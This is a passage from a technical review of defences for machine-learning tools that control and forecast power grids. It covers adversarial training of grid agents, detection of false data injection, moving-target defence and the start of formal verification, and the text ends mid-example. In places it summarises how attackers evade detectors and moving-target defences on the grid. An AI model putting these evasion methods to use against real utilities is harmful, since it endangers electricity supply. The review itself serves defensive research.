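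Solving the full problem means training the agent and the attacker in turn, over and over, because each improvement in one changes the best response of the other. Earlier work on reinforcement learning had found that this converges slowly and doesn't make the agent more robust. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, cited that experience and used a cheaper variant with a single, fixed attacker:

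1. Train the agent in the ordinary way, with no attacker. They used 100 epochs, or rounds of training.
2. Freeze the agent and train an attacker against it by reinforcement learning. The attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.
3. Freeze the attacker and let it cut lines in the simulated grid while the agent responds.
4. Adjust the agent's settings in the direction that raises its reward under attack, then repeat steps 3 and 4 for another 100 epochs.

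The first step turned out to matter. Agents that started from random settings were difficult to train under attack.

### The 2021 experiment

Pan and colleagues applied this method to the KAIST-agent, which had won a 2020 round of Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition series that RTE launched in 2019. The agent's simulated grid had 36 substations and 59 lines, about a third of a standard 118-bus test grid.

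The attacker could cut one line every 50 steps, or a little over four hours at five minutes a step. It could choose from about a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues had excluded the lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout, although a real attacker would presumably target those first. An episode ended with a blackout or after 864 steps (three days).

The table compares the learned attacker with two simpler ones by the average number of steps before a blackout. The random attacker picked any permitted line, and the weighted-random attacker favoured heavily loaded lines.

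| Attacker used in training | No attack | Random | Weighted random | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Weighted random | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned attacker raised the agent's survival time under that attacker from 46 steps (under four hours) to 333 (almost 28 hours). It also helped against the two simpler attackers, which the agent had not faced in training. With no attack, the agent completed all ten evaluation episodes without a blackout.

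Training an agent against random outages gave it some protection from random outages but none from the learned attacker. The trained agent lasted 24 steps against that attacker, while an agent without this training lasted 46. A utility that trained an agent on ordinary equipment failures could therefore see its test results improve but still be no safer from a deliberate attack.

The comparison with the two simpler attackers also suggests that the defended agent did not improve merely because it trained for an extra 100 epochs. The agents trained against random outages apparently had the same extra training, and their results were much worse.

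In one pair of simulations, the attacker cut the line between substations 9 and 10. One step later, the defended agent had spread the load over other lines, as it had learned to do, while the original agent had let the line between substations 4 and 5 overload. The original agent's grid became unstable at the sixth step and soon blacked out.

### Would the gain survive a new attacker?

The defended agent had learned to survive several attacks, but it still failed well before the end of the three days. It lasted 333 steps, in which the attacker had time for about six cuts. Its score under the learned attacker was −39, on a scale where an agent that does nothing on an unattacked grid scores zero.

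Pan and colleagues trained the agent against a fixed attacker and left the full contest between the two for future work. They do not report training a new attacker against the defended agent. The 333 steps therefore measure resistance to a familiar attacker, not to an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

The results weakly suggest that a new attacker would do better. After the training, the agent survived about as long against the learned attacker (333 steps) as against random outages (308 steps), although its score was still lower against the learned attacker. An attacker that hardly beats chance is probably no longer targeting the agent's weak points, and a new one could search for them. The agent might still keep much of its gain against a new attacker, but the experiment can't show how much.

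The experiment also tested only one kind of attack, in which the attacker changed the grid but left all the readings accurate. The result is therefore evidence about physical disruption and remote switching. It doesn't show how the agent would behave on falsified data.

### The best agent on a calm day

Before testing the defence, Pan and colleagues tested attackers on agents that the attackers had not been trained against. The KAIST-agent had won a competition in which the NANYANG-agent came third, and the D3QN-agent was a simple baseline. The table again shows the number of steps before a blackout.

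| Attacker trained against | KAIST-agent | NANYANG-agent | D3QN-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no attack) | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| KAIST-agent | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| NANYANG-agent | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| D3QN-agent | 444 | 409 | 25 |

Attacks transferred well from one agent to another, especially when the attacker had trained against a strong agent. The attacker trained against the KAIST-agent cut the NANYANG-agent's survival from 451 steps to 98. It had apparently learned which lines matter to the grid, as well as how the KAIST-agent behaves. Keeping an agent secret would therefore give little protection, as with the stability model that Song and colleagues attacked.

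The KAIST-agent was clearly the best without an attack but not the most robust, so a buyer who ranked the two agents by their performance without an attack would have chosen the less robust one. The first row of attacks is a slightly unfair comparison, since that attacker had practised on the KAIST-agent. But the KAIST-agent also failed sooner than the NANYANG-agent against the attacker that had practised on the NANYANG-agent. The last row is less clear, because the KAIST-agent lasted a little longer there but scored lower.

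Pan and colleagues suggest that the NANYANG-agent may be robust because it is an ensemble, which combines two agents. van der Sar and colleagues explain that the second agent takes over when a simulation shows that the first has not proposed a good action. Having two agents could plausibly help, since one attack may not mislead both in the same way, but nobody tested each agent alone. The simulation check could explain the robustness just as well. An attacker trained against the NANYANG-agent still cut its survival by more than half.

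### Opponents in the competitions

The weighted-random attacker in Pan and colleagues' comparison came from the competitions. Omnes, Marot and Donnot designed it at RTE and describe it in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020). Once a day, at a random time, it cut one of ten lines for four hours. It was more likely to cut a line the more heavily loaded that line was compared with its usual load. They wanted the attacks to be dangerous but spread fairly evenly over the lines, so that competitors couldn't predict them. They considered a trained attacker but would have needed a range of reliable agents to train it against.

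They then ran agents from two competitions on the same 36-substation grid, with and without this opponent. Agents scored zero for doing nothing and 80 for completing a scenario, with up to 20 more for low operating costs. The score of an agent from the earlier competition, which had no opponent, fell from 58 to 19 with the opponent present. Of three agents from the later competition, which did have one, two fell from 71 to 61 and from 64 to 52, and the one that scored highest without the opponent fell the most, from 74 to 45.

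These figures compare agents built by different teams, not one agent before and after adversarial training. Omnes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully conclude that the training caused the difference, because they had only one strong agent from the earlier competition.

They also checked whether the agents prepared for attacks or only reacted to them. At every step they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and recorded any overload that occurred before the agent could respond. One of the three later agents was clearly better prepared than the rest. The other two did no better than a baseline that only reconnects lines, despite their good competition scores. These two agents probably relied on correcting the grid after a line was lost, which works only if the agent has time to act and the data it receives after the loss are correct.

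Success against this opponent did not carry over to a learned attacker. Pan and colleagues tested the PARL-agent, which won the later competition. It survived all 864 steps with no attack, 155 under a weighted-random attacker and 7 under a learned one. Both attackers struck more often than the competition's opponent, which may partly explain the fall to 155. The further fall to 7 occurred because the learned attacker chose its target lines better.

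Many recent studies still use random opponents. In *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of standard tests for grid agents, the opponent disconnects a line at random to represent events such as bad weather. The opponent in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) picks at random from a fixed list of lines and waits between attacks. These are useful tests of reliability, but given the results from 2021, they are weak evidence of how well an agent would withstand a deliberate attacker.

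### Later results with random opponents

Van der Sar and colleagues trained a standard PPO agent on a 14-bus grid with and without an opponent, using five random starting points for each. The test episodes lasted about a month. Under attack, the agent trained without an opponent survived 4.7% of the steps and the one trained with an opponent survived 5.7%, and neither completed an episode.

The opponent may have been too strong. Van der Sar and colleagues mention another study which found that losing certain lines left this network almost impossible to operate, which training cannot fix. Five times as much training raised survival only to 6.0%, and combining the best settings from all their experiments raised it to 8.6%. Even this agent defended the small grid less well than a greedy search, which simulates the available actions and takes the one with the best immediate result.

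Some competition teams ran the simulation during training instead. Training usually starts by reducing the huge number of possible actions to a short list. One team, whose work van der Sar and colleagues describe, lengthened this list from 208 actions to 508 by adding actions that would keep the grid secure if another line were lost. The agent's score in the competition with an opponent rose from 46.9 to 49.1, although the team had also made other improvements. The 2023 winner's list also included the best responses to attacks on particular lines.

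Another approach changes the agent's reward. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues, 2025) compared agents rewarded only for spare line capacity with agents also rewarded for switching less and staying close to the grid's normal layout. It tested them on a 5-bus grid with lines cut at random. The figures show how much of a one-week episode the agents survived.

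| Line cuts | One objective | Several objectives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 94.8% |
| Up to two a day | 58.6% | 97.7% |
| Up to four a day | 66.5% | 90.3% |

The idea makes sense, since a grid close to its normal layout usually has more alternative routes for power when a line fails. But these numbers are noisy. The agents with one objective did better with four cuts a day than with two, and those with several objectives did better with two than with none. There were only two test scenarios, and Lautenbacher and colleagues kept the longest-lasting of a set of agents trained with several objectives, which gave that approach an advantage. The true improvement is probably smaller than the 39 percentage points in the middle row.

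### Training on falsified readings

The clearest results on false data come from voltage control. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang simulated a 123-bus distribution network with 20 solar installations. Once an hour, the agent adjusted the solar inverters, batteries and other equipment to keep voltages between 0.95 and 1.05 times their normal value. The attacker could change each voltage reading by up to 0.1, the full width of that range, so a normal voltage could appear far outside it.

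For the first 1,000 of 9,000 training episodes, the agent learned from unaltered readings. After that, the training procedure replaced them with falsified readings about half the time. The agent then learned how good its actions were from the readings it would see under attack. One version of the agent trained against the single-step fast gradient sign method, and another against projected gradient descent with 20 steps.

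The table shows how many times voltages went outside the permitted band in 50 simulated days.

| Training | Single-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Honest readings only | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Single-step attack | 0 | 257 |
| Multi-step attack | 0 | 0 |

This test is more demanding than the 2021 one in an important respect, because a gradient attack uses the network it is attacking, so the attacks on the defended agents were apparently calculated from those agents. Adversarial training still eliminated the violations, but only when it used the stronger attack.

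However, Chung and Zhang tested only attacks with the same size limit and number of steps as those in training. Their attacker could alter only voltage readings, not, for example, the reported charge of a battery. The undefended agent also broke the voltage limits 650 times even when its readings were unaltered. It may not have learned its task well, in which case some of the improvement came from better learning in general rather than resistance to attack.

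Adversarial training is harder to apply to forecasting, at least for large models. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* argues that it would probably be too expensive for AI weather models or make them less accurate than traditional forecasts. The paper does not test this experimentally, but training such a model even once is already very expensive.

Electricity demand forecasts can use much simpler models, which may not need simulated attacks for their defence. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) applies robust fitting, which limits the influence of records that don't match the rest, to a linear regression forecast. The attacks in the paper raise or lower a randomly chosen share of past consumption figures. A real attacker could instead target a few expensive hours, as in the backdoor attack described in the previous section,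 and those changes could be harder to recognise as outliers.

Even a well-defended forecast may not be accurate enough for the decision that depends on it. The restoration plan that Chao and colleagues tested failed because of a forecasting error of less than 1%. Training of any kind probably couldn't keep a demand forecast that accurate under attack, so a plan like this needs more reserve whether or not the forecasting tool has been trained against attacks.

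### Attacks outside the training set

The 257 violations in the voltage test show that protection can fail against attacks not used in training. The agent trained on the single-step attack handled that attack perfectly, but a stronger version with the same size limit still succeeded. Protection carried over from the stronger attack to the weaker one, but only partly in the other direction. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern with cut lines.

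This suggests training against the strongest attack available, but it isn't always obvious which attack that is. *Trustworthiness of Deep Learning Under Adversarial Attacks in Power Systems* applies three attacks to neural networks that classify events on a small test system with two generators and two lines. When the network only had to distinguish attacks from normal operation, the most damaging method altered the few most influential inputs and cut accuracy from 77% to 47%. With three classes of event, the fast gradient sign method did the most damage. When the network had to identify the exact event among dozens, a method that looks for the smallest change that flips the answer cut accuracy from about 61% to under 5%.

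The procedure also put altered records into the training data, so the exact numbers may reflect poisoning as well as attacks on a finished model. But the ranking of the attacks changed with the task, even though the data came from the same system. A developer who found the worst attack on one task and trained only against it could leave a tool for another task exposed to a different attack.

Attacks that differ more from those used in training are a bigger problem. An agent trained with missing lines has learned to reroute power, but this helps little if false readings hide the overload. An agent trained with small errors in every voltage reading may not have learned to handle false readings that are consistent with each other, and no training can help it when those readings match an ordinary state of the grid.

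### The cost in ordinary performance and computing

The evidence is mixed on whether making power-grid tools robust to attacks reduces their accuracy in normal conditions. Developers often expect it to, because a model that ignores suspicious changes in its inputs may also ignore some real ones. However, the agent trained against the learned attacker in 2021 scored 56 when it was not under attack, up from 41 before that training. In the voltage study, the average reward on unaltered readings improved slightly, from −7.11 to −6.73.

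In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) found that an opponent could even speed up learning. They measured how many training steps an agent needed before it could run a 5-substation grid for a week without failing and keep succeeding in later checks. On one of the two test weeks that the agents never saw in training, the best design needed about 110,000 steps with an opponent and 1.45 million without one, on average, though the result varied greatly between the five runs. The opponent exposed the agents to difficult situations that they would otherwise rarely have met.

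Van der Sar and colleagues found the opposite. On their 14-bus grid without attacks, the agent trained in calm conditions survived 87% of the steps, while the one trained with an opponent survived only 58%. That is a very large loss for a gain of one percentage point in survival under attack. The two agents also had different training settings, which may explain part of the gap. When both agents waited until a line reached 99% of its limit before acting, instead of 95%, survival rose to 97% and 81%. Careful tuning can therefore reduce the loss, though it didn't eliminate it here.

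These studies' results may differ because of how strong the opponent was and how much training the agent had before facing it. Pan and colleagues started with a trained agent and removed unsurvivable attacks. The voltage agent also trained on untampered readings first. In van der Sar and colleagues' experiment, the opponent was present throughout training and usually ended an episode within the first couple of days, so the agent probably saw too little normal operation to learn it well. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the opponent's strength or when it appears.

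The amount of computing needed also depends on the method. The fixed-attacker method requires training a second policy and then continuing to train the first. In the voltage study, each falsified state required 20 gradient calculations, and the full max-min problem would need many rounds of training on both sides. But training with an opponent can also be faster. Van der Sar and colleagues' agents took 350 to 460 minutes to train without an opponent and 87 to 124 minutes with one. The researchers measured training length by the number of times the agent had to act, and attacks made the agent act more often.

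Almost all of this computation takes place before the tool enters service. This was one reason the approach appealed to Omnes and colleagues, who wanted agents that could prepare for the loss of a line without simulating every possible loss while the grid was running.

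## Can manipulated data be caught before the tool uses it?

Checks on incoming data can catch many crude manipulations and some subtle ones. Unlike adversarial training, they leave the model unchanged and are meant to keep false inputs from reaching it. In simulation, some detectors catch more than 95% of attacks. They do worse when the attack is new to them, when an attacker designs it to evade them, or when the test data come from a later period than the training data. Because attacks are rare, most alarms will be false even with a very accurate detector.

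### What each check can catch

The first safeguard is authentication at the meter. The meter attaches to each message a code that only the genuine device can produce, and the control centre rejects messages forged or altered on the way. This doesn't help if the attacker controls the meter itself, or if a genuine supplier sends a weather forecast that is already wrong.

The next place to look for manipulated data is the communications network. Message headers show which devices are communicating, how often and with what type of message. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a detector that used only this information. The test used real traffic in IEC 104, a standard protocol for substation communications. The detector wrongly flagged 2.4% of normal two-minute windows. It caught 98% of windows in which an attacker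 blocked reports and 87% of those in which an attacker replayed old messages, but only 11% of those in which an attacker changed a value. A better model wouldn't solve this, because the changed value isn't in the headers.

Software can check that a reading lies in a plausible range and hasn't changed faster than the equipment allows. State estimation applies the residual test, which checks the readings against physical laws. An independent sensor, such as a phasor measurement unit with its own communications link, provides another comparison. If both sensors send data through the same gateway, an attacker who compromises it can falsify both readings. Inputs that bypass state estimation, such as a battery's reported charge, get only the range checks and any independent comparison the utility has arranged.

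Hoque and colleagues also compared types of data on a simulated 14-bus grid. They set each detector to flag about 5% of normal data, so a detection rate of 6% or 7% is hardly better than chance.

| Data used | Disrupted messages | Crudely changed values | Consistent false values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Residuals | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

Attackers with partial knowledge of the grid were the easiest to catch, because they made large changes that didn't fit together. Keeping the network model secret therefore still has some value.

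### What a learned detector adds

The residual test checks readings from only a single moment. A learned detector can also compare readings with the grid's usual behaviour. False readings may describe a state that is physically possible but very unusual, such as one town using almost no power on an evening when its neighbours are using a lot.

Developers usually train such a detector on normal readings and simulated attacks, so it may recognise only the attacks it was trained on. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) trained three types of classifier on the classical attack from 2011. All three scored at least 0.96 on that attack by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. On false readings generated by neural networks, none scored above 0.69, and one type scored zero in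 all six tests.

A much simpler test worked better, because the generated readings were too clean. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the average reading for each situation and leaves out the random meter noise, which it can't predict. Its false readings therefore fit together unusually well. The ordinary test flags only a large weighted sum of squared residuals, J, but the new test also flags a small one:

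raise an alarm if J < τ_low or J > τ_high

On the 14-bus grid, the median J was 40.2 for normal readings and between 1.9 and 10.0 for the three attacks. The two-sided test caught 89% to 99% of attacks on the 14-bus and 118-bus grids and falsely flagged about 4% of normal data. The ordinary test caught at most 5% of attacks.

This improvement takes little extra work, since the control room already calculates J. But the experiment did not include attackers who knew about the lower limit. Such attackers could try adding realistic noise to their false readings. Detection also fell to 70% in a test where the noise on different meters was correlated.

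Other detectors look at how the estimated state changes over time. One of Hoque and colleagues' tests predicts the next state from the recent trend and adds up the prediction errors. An attacker can evade it by introducing the false data slowly, so that the trend adjusts to them. Their second test uses the fact that voltages across a grid tend to move together. On the 14-bus grid, six patterns of variation were enough to describe the normal behaviour of 27 estimated quantities. The test measures how much of the current state those patterns leave unexplained:

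ρ = ‖(I − P)q‖

Here q is the estimated state on a standardised scale, P keeps the part of q that the usual patterns explain, and I − P keeps the rest. A false shift in one voltage angle raises ρ no matter how slowly the attacker introduces it. The table shows the share of attacks each test caught in 50 trials at each attack speed, with speed measured in degrees of false angle per time step.

| Speed of attack | Trend test, 14 buses | Pattern test, 14 buses | Trend test, 118 buses | Pattern test, 118 buses |
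|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

A patient attacker on the larger grid therefore had about an even chance of evading the better test throughout the trial. The demand data were synthetic, and real demand might take more patterns to describe because holidays and storms affect it.

### Attacks on the detector

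A learned detector is itself a model, so an attacker can craft adversarial examples against it. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, start with false data a that pass the residual test but not the detector f. The attacker then looks for the smallest extra change δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(z + a + δ) = 0 and δ = Hc′

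To go undetected, the attack must meet two conditions. The detector must label the manipulated readings as normal, and the readings must stay consistent with one another, for some false shift c′ in the voltage angles. Attackers who knew the defended model evaded four fixed defences, including two forms of adversarial training, every time on grids of 14, 30 and 118 buses. Most experiments on adversarial training leave out this kind of adaptive attack.

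An attacker may not need to see inside the detector. In *HKD-ACPA*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) attacked a detector that identifies which power lines someone has cut or altered. Their attacker damages lines in one area, blocks the readings from that area and falsifies a few readings at neighbouring buses. The attacker trains a copy of the detector on some of its past outputs, which were intercepted, a method called knowledge distillation. The copy uses only local readings, so a second model corrects its confidence scores to match the original's more closely. A reinforcement-learning agent then selects up to nine readings to falsify, and a gradient method sets the changes, each at most 25%.

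| | 30 buses, before | 30 buses, after | 118 buses, before | 118 buses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Damaged lines missed | 30% | 44% | 25% | 33% |
| Intact lines wrongly flagged | 5% | 50% | 30% | 42% |

Without querying the detector, the attack did more damage at this budget than two methods that queried it. A detection rate measured without an attack on the detector can therefore be far too optimistic, even if the utility keeps the model secret. The detector's outputs also need protection, and Ren and colleagues suggest encrypting the confidence scores or making them less precise.

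However, the detector was already missing at least a quarter of the damaged lines. The false readings also don't appear to have to obey the power-flow equations, so a residual test might have caught some of them. Ren and colleagues recommend adding such a test and authenticating the most influential buses around the blocked area.

### Why evading detection limits the harm

To attack a grid successfully, false readings have to pass both the residual test and the learned detector and still cause a harmful decision. An attacker trying to fool an image classifier can change any pixel and only needs it to output the wrong label.

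In the three-bus triangle from the section on attacks, the attacker wanted to hide an overload on line 1–2, which carried 0.9 against a limit of 0.8. If the attacker only had to fool a classifier, they could change all three readings independently. To pass the residual test as well, they can freely choose only two values, the false angles at buses 2 and 3. To hide the overload, they must lower the reading on line 1–2 by at least 0.1. If a learned detector flags any change above 0.15, only changes between 0.1 and 0.15 are both harmful and hidden. A detector can therefore be useful even if it misses changes that are too small to cause harm.

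Hoque and colleagues found that an attacker who had to pass only the residual tests could shift one estimated voltage angle by 4 degrees without an alarm. On the 14-bus grid, the pattern test detected shifts above about 0.36 degrees. Chen and colleagues found that to hide a larger attack, the attacker had to alter it more or weaken it. But a small angle error can still mean a large error in the flow on some lines. An attacker who coordinates changes at several buses may also be able to imitate a normal pattern, and Hoque and colleagues did not test a fully adaptive attack of that kind.

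Physical limits alone don't make a detector safe. In another 14-bus test, Hoque and colleagues searched only for false states that satisfied the simplified power-flow equations and kept a meaningful error in a chosen angle. The detector caught 26% of these attacks. Training it on similar attacks raised this to 53% but reduced its accuracy on ordinary data.

### Changing what the attacker needs to know

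Attackers usually need to know the grid's electrical properties to make false data consistent. A moving-target defence changes those properties regularly so that the attacker's information goes out of date. Operators can do this with devices that alter a line's reactance, which determines how much power flows for a given difference in voltage angle. According to *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (2021), studies typically assume a maximum change in reactance of 20% to 50%.

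Suppose the operator raises the reactance of line 2–3 in the triangle by 25%. The same angle difference now produces only 0.8 times as much flow, so the rule for consistent readings becomes

flow on 1–2 + (flow on 2–3) / 0.8 = flow on 1–3

An attacker using the old rule lowers the reading on line 1–2 by 0.3 and raises the one on line 2–3 by 0.3. The left side changes by −0.3 + 0.375, leaving a discrepancy of 0.075. This gives a combined residual of about 0.04, compared with 0.17 when the attacker falsified only one meter. Ordinary meter noise could easily hide a residual that small, so small changes in reactance may not be enough.

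Chen and colleagues combined this method with a pool of ten learned detectors that vote on each set of readings. They made the detectors differ by randomly changing their settings and retraining them on different attacks. They also proposed replacing the pool regularly. The results are for a 14-bus grid.

| Defence | Attacks caught | Increase in generation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten detectors alone | 94.2% | 0% |
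| Large reactance changes alone | over 99% | 1.6% |
| Small reactance changes and ten detectors | over 99% | 0.1% |

Small reactance changes alone caught only 9%, so the combination made a large difference. But the comparison with fixed defences is uneven, because the attackers who beat those defences knew the current model, while those facing the combined defence knew only an earlier detector and the old reactances. The result of over 99% therefore depends on changing both the detector and the reactances before the attacker can learn them. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that changes every few hours would be often enough.

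An attacker may not need to know the new reactances. Sun, Esnaola and Poor (2024), in *Stealth Attacks Against Moving Target Defense for Smart Grid*, proved for the simplified linear model that knowing which lines vary can be enough. The attacker chooses false angles that leave the flow on those lines unchanged. In the triangle, raising the angles at buses 2 and 3 by the same 0.3 lowers the readings on lines 1–2 and 1–3 by 0.3 each and leaves the reading on line 2–3 unchanged. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the reactance of line 2–3 to keep the overload on line 1–2 hidden.

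Sun and colleagues showed that operators can rule out this method by varying the reactance of a set of lines that connects every bus without forming a loop. This requires changing two lines in the triangle and 117 on a 118-bus grid. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) also found that the choice of lines matters more than the size of the reactance changes, which had almost no effect on how many independent ways the attacker had to stay hidden. Each change also complicates the use of learned controllers, because it alters the grid on which they were trained.

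### Protecting selected meters

A utility can instead secure some of its meters well enough that an attacker can't change their readings. It needs at least as many well-placed protected meters as there are unknown angles to rule out every consistent attack in the linear model. In the triangle, two are enough, because the attacker can't shift either angle while leaving both protected readings unchanged.

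That could still be expensive on a large grid, so the utility may protect only the quantities that matter most. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) looks for the cheapest set of meters that prevents hidden attacks on chosen parts of the estimated state. In the triangle, protecting the meter on line 1–2 is enough to stop an attacker from hiding an overload there, although they could still falsify the flows on the other two lines.

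Another option is to make attacks harder without ruling them out. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) shows how to choose meters so that any hidden attack must alter at least a given number of readings. This suits a threat model in which the attacker can reach only a few substations. Chen and colleagues note that tamper-proof hardware and encryption have high capital costs. But protecting meters, unlike using a learned detector, doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

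### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose an attacker has falsified one set of readings in every 100,000. A detector catches 99% of attacked sets and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. On average, 100,000 sets produce

true alarms: 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1

false alarms: 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

About one alarm in 1,000 is therefore genuine. A control room that checks one set a minute will get about 14 false alarms a day and one attacked set about every ten weeks, so operators would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

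Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms but can miss attacks that only one of them detects. In Hoque and colleagues' comparison, network traffic revealed disrupted messages and residuals revealed crudely changed values, so requiring both to agree would miss most attacks of either type. If the detectors' errors were independent, the pair would still catch 98% of attacks, with only about ten false alarms for each true one, but detectors with independent errors often respond to different attacks.

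Published accuracy may also be too high because of leakage, where information about the test data gets into the training data. Hoque and colleagues studied 1,529 half-second windows of grid measurements and network traffic, covering normal operation and five attacks. Neighbouring windows are almost identical, so if a researcher shuffles them before splitting the data, the detector trains on near-copies of its test cases. The scores below are F1 averaged over the six classes.

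| How the data were split | Score |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 0.96 |
| Blocks of neighbouring windows kept together | 0.93 |
| Training on earlier data, testing on the next block, eight times | 0.88 |
| Training on the first 75%, testing on the last 25% | 0.80 |

All five model types scored 0.05 to 0.12 lower on later data than on shuffled data. The best four differed by only 0.03 on the later data. A ranking of detectors based on shuffled data may therefore mean very little. Even the score of 0.80 could be too high, because each attack came from a separate recording session and the model may have learned to recognise the session.

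The high detection rates from simulated grids don't show how well detection would work as a real grid changes. Chen and colleagues generated independent snapshots, which avoided leakage between neighbouring windows, but their training and test data came from the same simulator, with demand at each bus drawn at random from the same range.

### Repairing the data

Discarding suspicious data may leave a forecasting tool without the input it needs, so Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to repair such data in *Detect, Repair and Audit*. Their tool forecasts electricity demand using models adapted from language-model methods. Six small models each check different evidence, such as the time of day or how well a forecast matches recent data, and a seventh determines whether to accept the input. Reinforcement learning trains them together, with penalties for missed attacks, false alarms and delay.

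If the system rejects an input, it separates the demand curve into a slow trend and four levels of faster variation. It then uses a similar period from the same customer's clean history to decide how much of the fast variation to remove. If no past period is similar enough, it uses a simple forecast based on recent demand instead.

The best version of the detector had F1 scores between 0.92 and 1.00 across three datasets and two attack methods, while other versions scored as low as 0.78. Shi and colleagues tested the detector on regional data from later periods and on household data from customers not used in training, which avoids the leakage problem. But they trained and tested it on the same attack methods, neither of which targeted the detector.

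Repair cut the squared error in the input by 35% to 83%, but a lot of error remained. Replacing the whole demand curve with its true average would give an error score of 1. The repaired inputs scored between 1.6 and 1.9 on the two regional datasets and far worse on the household data. The improvement in forecasts depended on the forecasting model. Repair cut the squared error relative to a forecast from clean data by 39% to 89% with one model, but by only 9% to 45% with another. In the best case, this forecast error fell from 10.4 to 1.1.

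When the system declined to repair doubtful cases, the share of repairs that made a forecast worse fell from 5.4% to 2.1%. During rare events, however, it could repair only 55% of rejected inputs, and 9.7% of those repairs made the forecast worse. Operators most need a good forecast in unusual conditions, when historical data is least useful.

The third part of the defence uses a language model to search equipment logs for signs of attack. The model must cite the log entries behind each alert, and a person decides what to do. In a simulated month, it caught 14 of 18 attack windows and raised five false alerts in 180 normal windows. It caught all seven attacks modelled on Industroyer, the malware behind a 2016 blackout, but only two of the four in which an intruder manipulated measurements to mislead the control centre. About three quarters of its alerts were correct, largely because one window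 in 11 contained an attack. If only one in 10,000 did, the same error rates would give about 360 false alerts for each true one.

### What to do when an alarm sounds

The response to an alarm should depend on how likely it is to be genuine. If p is that probability, L the loss a response would prevent and C its cost, responding is worthwhile when

p × L > C

In the base-rate example p is about 0.001, so the response must prevent a loss at least 1,000 times its cost. That rules out shutting down a useful tool at every alarm, but automatically comparing the data with a protected meter may still be justified. If the data also disagree with the meter, a more expensive response is much easier to justify.

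The right response to suspect data also depends on the tool's role. A forecasting tool can use repaired data or a simpler forecast. An advisory tool can mark its recommendation as based on doubtful readings, so the operator checks them before acting. A tool that controls equipment should stop taking actions that depend on those readings and switch to a fallback that doesn't use them. Freezing its last command could be dangerous if a line is already overloaded.

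Hoque and colleagues suggest referring uncertain cases to a person or a slower check. In their data, the least certain 20% of windows contained 88% of the detector's errors. But with a window every half second, referring that 20% would mean a referral every 2.5 seconds on average, so most of them would need an automatic second check.

An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. Ren and colleagues' attack raised the share of intact lines wrongly flagged on the 30-bus grid from 5% to 50%. If every alarm switched the tool off, the attacker could disable it without getting a false reading past the detector.

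The utility needs a record of every response to suspect data. Shi and colleagues give each input an identifier that links it to the detector's decision, any repair, the resulting forecast and the operator's action. They also store a digital fingerprint of the original readings. The fingerprint can reveal later tampering but can't restore the data, so the utility would have to keep the readings themselves to reverse a repair after a false alarm.

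## Can a tool be proved safe for every small change to its inputs?

For small neural networks and modestly sized grids, engineers can sometimes use formal verification to prove that no input change within a stated size will push a tool's output past a limit. Such a proof covers every attack within that size, whereas a test covers only the attacks somebody tried. In the voltage-control study, for example, one agent withstood the single-step attack but not a stronger attack of the same size. A proof for that size of change would have had to cover both.

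If f is the tool's output, x the true input and L the limit, a test checks that f(x + δ) ≤ L for each false change δ that someone tried. Verification has to establish that

max over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of f(x + δ) ≤ L

where ε is the largest change the proof covers. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, distinguish local robustness, which concerns a single sample, from global robustness. A global proof replaces x with a whole range of operating conditions, such as every level of demand between 60% and 100% of normal.

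Researchers call a tool "certified" when the proven bound stays within the limit. The word doesn't mean a regulator has approved the tool. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), which verifies an automated steering system, describes such a bound as only one part of a safety case.

### A small network worked by hand

Most of the networks in this research are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Take a network with two inputs,

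y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with readings x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. An attacker can change each reading by up to 0.1, and the output must not exceed 1.3.

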